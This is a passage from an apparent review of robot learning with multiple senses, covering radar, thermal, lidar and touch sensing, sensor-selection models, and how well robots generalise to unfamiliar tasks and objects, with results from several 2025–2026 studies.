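Without the artificial data, MuseVLA succeeded in only 27.1% of the new tasks, and the version with raw data from all sensors in 25.0%. MuseVLA's design had more than doubled success on familiar tasks, but it made almost no difference on new ones until the training data became more varied. One reason is that the model often picked the wrong target for its sensor. In a separate check on 200 examples from new tasks, it chose the right sensor 85% of the time but named the right target only 40.5% of the time. The artificial data raised these figures to 100% and 82%.

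The new tasks were only moderately new. In one, the robot had to pick up a cloth bag with a ringing item inside and put it in a basket. It had practised finding ringing phones and putting things in baskets, but not picking up that bag, so this was compositional novelty. None of the tasks involved a new sensor or physical property. Liu and colleagues didn't report a camera-only score on the new tasks, so we don't know how much of the 66.7% depended on the extra sensors.

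In another test, the robot had to combine sensors. It had to use radar to find the occupied box, open the box, then use the thermal camera to choose a drink of the right temperature. It completed the whole sequence in 9 of 12 attempts.

### OmniVLA and the choice of tasks

*OmniVLA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system by some of the same researchers, laid sensor readings over the camera image in much the same way but didn't have the model choose a sensor. The robot succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 25% for a camera-only version and 56% for a version with raw sensor data. Each figure averages three tasks with 25 trials each.

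Raw data helped much more here than it helped π0 or MuseVLA. This may be because OmniVLA learned each task separately, while the later models had to learn all the tasks at once, with readings from every sensor, relevant or not.

Guo and colleagues also report results on "unseen" tasks, which used a different drink, foam boxes instead of cardboard ones and towels instead of T-shirts. But the robot first received 25 demonstrations of each task, so these results measure how quickly it learned rather than how it coped with something new. The overlay mainly helped it choose the right object, which it did in 92 to 100% of trials with the overlay and 52 to 76% with raw data. Earlier practice with several sensors mainly improved how it handled the objects.

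Both studies deliberately used tasks that an ordinary camera can't solve. Identical cans look the same whether they are hot or cold, and no amount of training will let a camera see into a closed box. The results therefore confirm that a robot does better when it has the information it needs, but they are much weaker evidence about robustness. A better test of robustness would start with a task the robot can do with an ordinary camera, such as picking up a mug, and then check whether adding a thermal camera keeps the robot working when the kitchen is full of steam.

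### Adding lidar to a wheeled robot

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (Salimpour and Hazara, 2026), researchers at Nokia Bell Labs trained five models to drive a simulated robot. In the hardest tasks, the robot had to keep moving to the end of the run without hitting obstacles. They trained each model with a camera alone, with a camera and depth images, which give the distance to each point, and with a camera, depth images and lidar.

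| Successful runs | Camera | Camera and depth | Camera, depth and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| π0.5 | 15% | 30% | 8% |
| ACT | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fifth model, SmolVLA, reached only 7% with all the sensors. Adding lidar raised GR00T's score by 28 points and lowered π0.5's by 22. The researchers fed in the lidar readings along with the robot's measurements of its own movement. GR00T seems to rely heavily on that input, while π0.5 depends more on images, which may explain the opposite effects.

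Salimpour and Hazara then masked one sensor at a time in the finished systems. GR00T travelled a much shorter distance without its lidar, often because it hit something or stopped early. Depth images reduced π0.5's collisions but sometimes slowed its progress. Losing the sensor that had helped GR00T most also did the most damage, as with the camera-lidar detectors in cars.

The scores in the table come from familiar conditions. In most of the unfamiliar conditions, the robot had cameras and a record of its own movement but no lidar. GR00T still succeeded in about 70% or more of runs when the scene, the camera angle or the starting position changed. All the models struggled when they had to drive to a kind of object they hadn't been trained on.

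They also failed when an instruction gave an unfamiliar distance, such as 2.5 metres. The robot was already measuring how far it had travelled, so it had the information it needed, but it could not connect a new number with that measurement.

### Touching unfamiliar objects

The clearest test of touch used a soft skin for robot hands that has 202 pressure sensors across the fingers and palm and costs less than $10 in materials. In *SoTa*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with and without touch to turn a box, lift one thin cup out of a stack and push a plug into a socket. They ran 40 trials in each condition.

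Touch raised the success rate on all three tasks when the objects were familiar. With unfamiliar objects or arrangements, it helped a lot with the box, did not help with the plug and made the robot worse at lifting cups. Yang and colleagues suggest that large boxes of different sizes press on much of the hand in a similar way, while the feel of a cup's rim depends on the cup. The robot had trained on only one object per task, so what it learned about touch may have been specific to that object.

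More varied practice helped. The researchers recorded people doing the same tasks with three objects each while wearing a matching glove, and used these recordings to train the part of the network that interprets sight and touch. The average success rate over eight conditions rose from 22.8% to 45.9%, with the largest relative gains in the unfamiliar ones. As in the MuseVLA result, the same sensors became much more useful once the training covered more objects. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be luck.

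Other evidence is mixed too. In *UniDex-ViTac* (2026), a robot hand picked up unfamiliar objects in 31 of 50 attempts with contact sensing and 27 of 50 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. With familiar objects, it succeeded in 42 of 60 attempts with contact sensing and 33 of 60 without it. Contact sensing seems, if anything, to have helped less with unfamiliar objects.

In *SoftVTBench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent benefit in simulation. They compared three robot models with and without touch on two sets of tasks that involved moving soft objects. Touch raised the success rate in all six comparisons when they changed the lighting or the object's weight or stiffness, and in four of six under familiar conditions. They take this consistency as a sign that touch mainly adds robustness, but the average gain was almost the same, at 6.4 percentage points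 in changed conditions and 6.1 in familiar ones. In changed conditions, touch also made two of the models more likely to squeeze the object too hard while completing the task.

### Why a robot may ignore its sense of touch

A robot can have touch sensors and hardly use them. In *TacInno*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) replaced the touch readings of four other models with a fixed signal meaning "no contact". The number of times each model successfully lifted a simulated can fell by at most 17%.

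The explanation is that most changes in touch are predictable. When a gripper closes on a can, the pressure on its fingers rises, but the robot could have expected this from the camera image and its own command to close. The useful part is what it couldn't have expected, such as the first sign of a slip. The researchers define this part, which they call tactile innovation, as

ν = ΔX − E[ ΔX | X, o, a ]

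Here ΔX is the change in the touch signal, and the second term is the expected change given the current touch signal X, the images o and the robot's actions a. If pressure rises by 5 units and the expected rise was 4, the innovation is 1.

The model learns to predict a compressed version of ν, which pushes it to use early signs of events such as slips. The real-robot tests included wiping a board, inserting a plug, standing a can upright and unscrewing a bottle cap, with 50 trials of each task.

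| Version of the robot | Average success |
|---|---|
| No touch | 51.5% |
| Touch, without the special training | 47.5% |
| Touch, with the special training | 70.5% |
| Touch, with the special training, then blanked | 40.0% |

Touch added 19 points, but only with the right training. The last row shows that a robot that relied on touch did worse after losing the signal than one that had never had touch, and *FELT* (2026) reports the same result on three of four tasks. The tasks in *TacInno* were familiar, so the study doesn't show whether its method would help with new objects. The method would be worth testing on the cups that the robot with the touch skin failed to handle.

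### When a walking robot should trust its feet

Designers of walking robots have worked for years on how to handle misleading information from one sense. A four-legged robot can feel the ground through sensors in its joints, but only after it puts a foot down. Cameras and lidar let it plan its steps ahead, but tall grass may look like a solid ledge, and deep snow may look like firm ground.

Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich published an influential solution in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022). They first trained a "teacher" network in simulation and gave it the exact shape and slipperiness of the ground. A "student" network then learned to copy the teacher using only the information a real robot would have, from its body sensors and from measurements of ground height around each foot.

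The researchers corrupted the height data during this training, sometimes slightly and sometimes so badly that it was useless. The student network had a memory of recent steps, and a gate that controlled how much of the height data got through. It learned to rely less on this data when the robot's feet kept landing higher or lower than the measurements implied. People similarly stop combining sight and sound when the two no longer seem to have the same cause, but the network had to learn this rule.

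The method is related to modality dropout, but it prepares a robot for false readings as well as missing ones. The simulation could leave out grass and snow because both cause the same trouble as corrupted height readings. The robot could therefore cope with sources of error it had never encountered, as long as their effects resembled something in its training. It completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

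Later work has extended this approach to humanoids, which fall over more easily. In *VB-Com* (2025), Junli Ren and colleagues gave a humanoid one walking controller that uses vision and another that relies only on body sensing. The robot switches to the second when its vision seems unreliable. Engineers can observe this switch, which is harder with a gate inside a network, but the robot loses all the benefits of vision while it uses the second controller.

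These robots provide the best evidence that several senses can protect a machine from sensory shift, but their task never changes. Learning to tell tall grass from a step by feel doesn't teach a robot where it is allowed to walk.

### Would people do better with the same sensors?

The experiments with MuseVLA, OmniVLA, the wheeled robot and the touch skin don't include a human score. The closest thing to one is the hiking time, which is a recommendation for walkers rather than a measured result.

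People could do most of MuseVLA's tasks without special equipment, by touching the drinks, following the ringing and lifting each box to feel whether it was empty. They would presumably succeed almost every time, while the robot succeeded 80.6% of the time. But radar lets the robot find the right box without touching any of them, which could be useful if there were 50 boxes or the contents were fragile.

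Giving people the same readings would be a better test of generalisation. Volunteers could look at the sensor pictures and point to the right object, or control the robot's hand remotely using only those pictures. On familiar tasks, people could do only slightly better than the full version of MuseVLA at pointing, because it already chose correctly 95.8% of the time. Most of its failures were in handling, so remote control would be the more interesting comparison. The researchers already had the equipment, since people had recorded the demonstrations by controlling the robot's hand with gloves.

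*TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) came close to such an experiment. Five people wore a glove with 137 sensor channels while they handled objects such as pillows, balls and opaque bottles. Vision-language models then compared pairs of recordings and answered questions such as which bottle was fuller. When the camera couldn't show the answer, four models averaged 49.8% with video alone, no better than guessing. Adding a text summary of the glove's readings raised this to 62.9%. The models did better still with the summary alone, at 68.7%, so in this case adding video lowered their accuracy.

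The researchers also trained one model on these questions and tested it with unfamiliar objects and an unfamiliar glove wearer. Touch raised its accuracy on hidden properties from 64.1% to 68.4%, but the gain was 1.7 points when every kind of property counted equally. The wearers could presumably feel which bottle was fuller, but Zeng and colleagues give no score in their main results for them or for people answering from the same numbers as the models.
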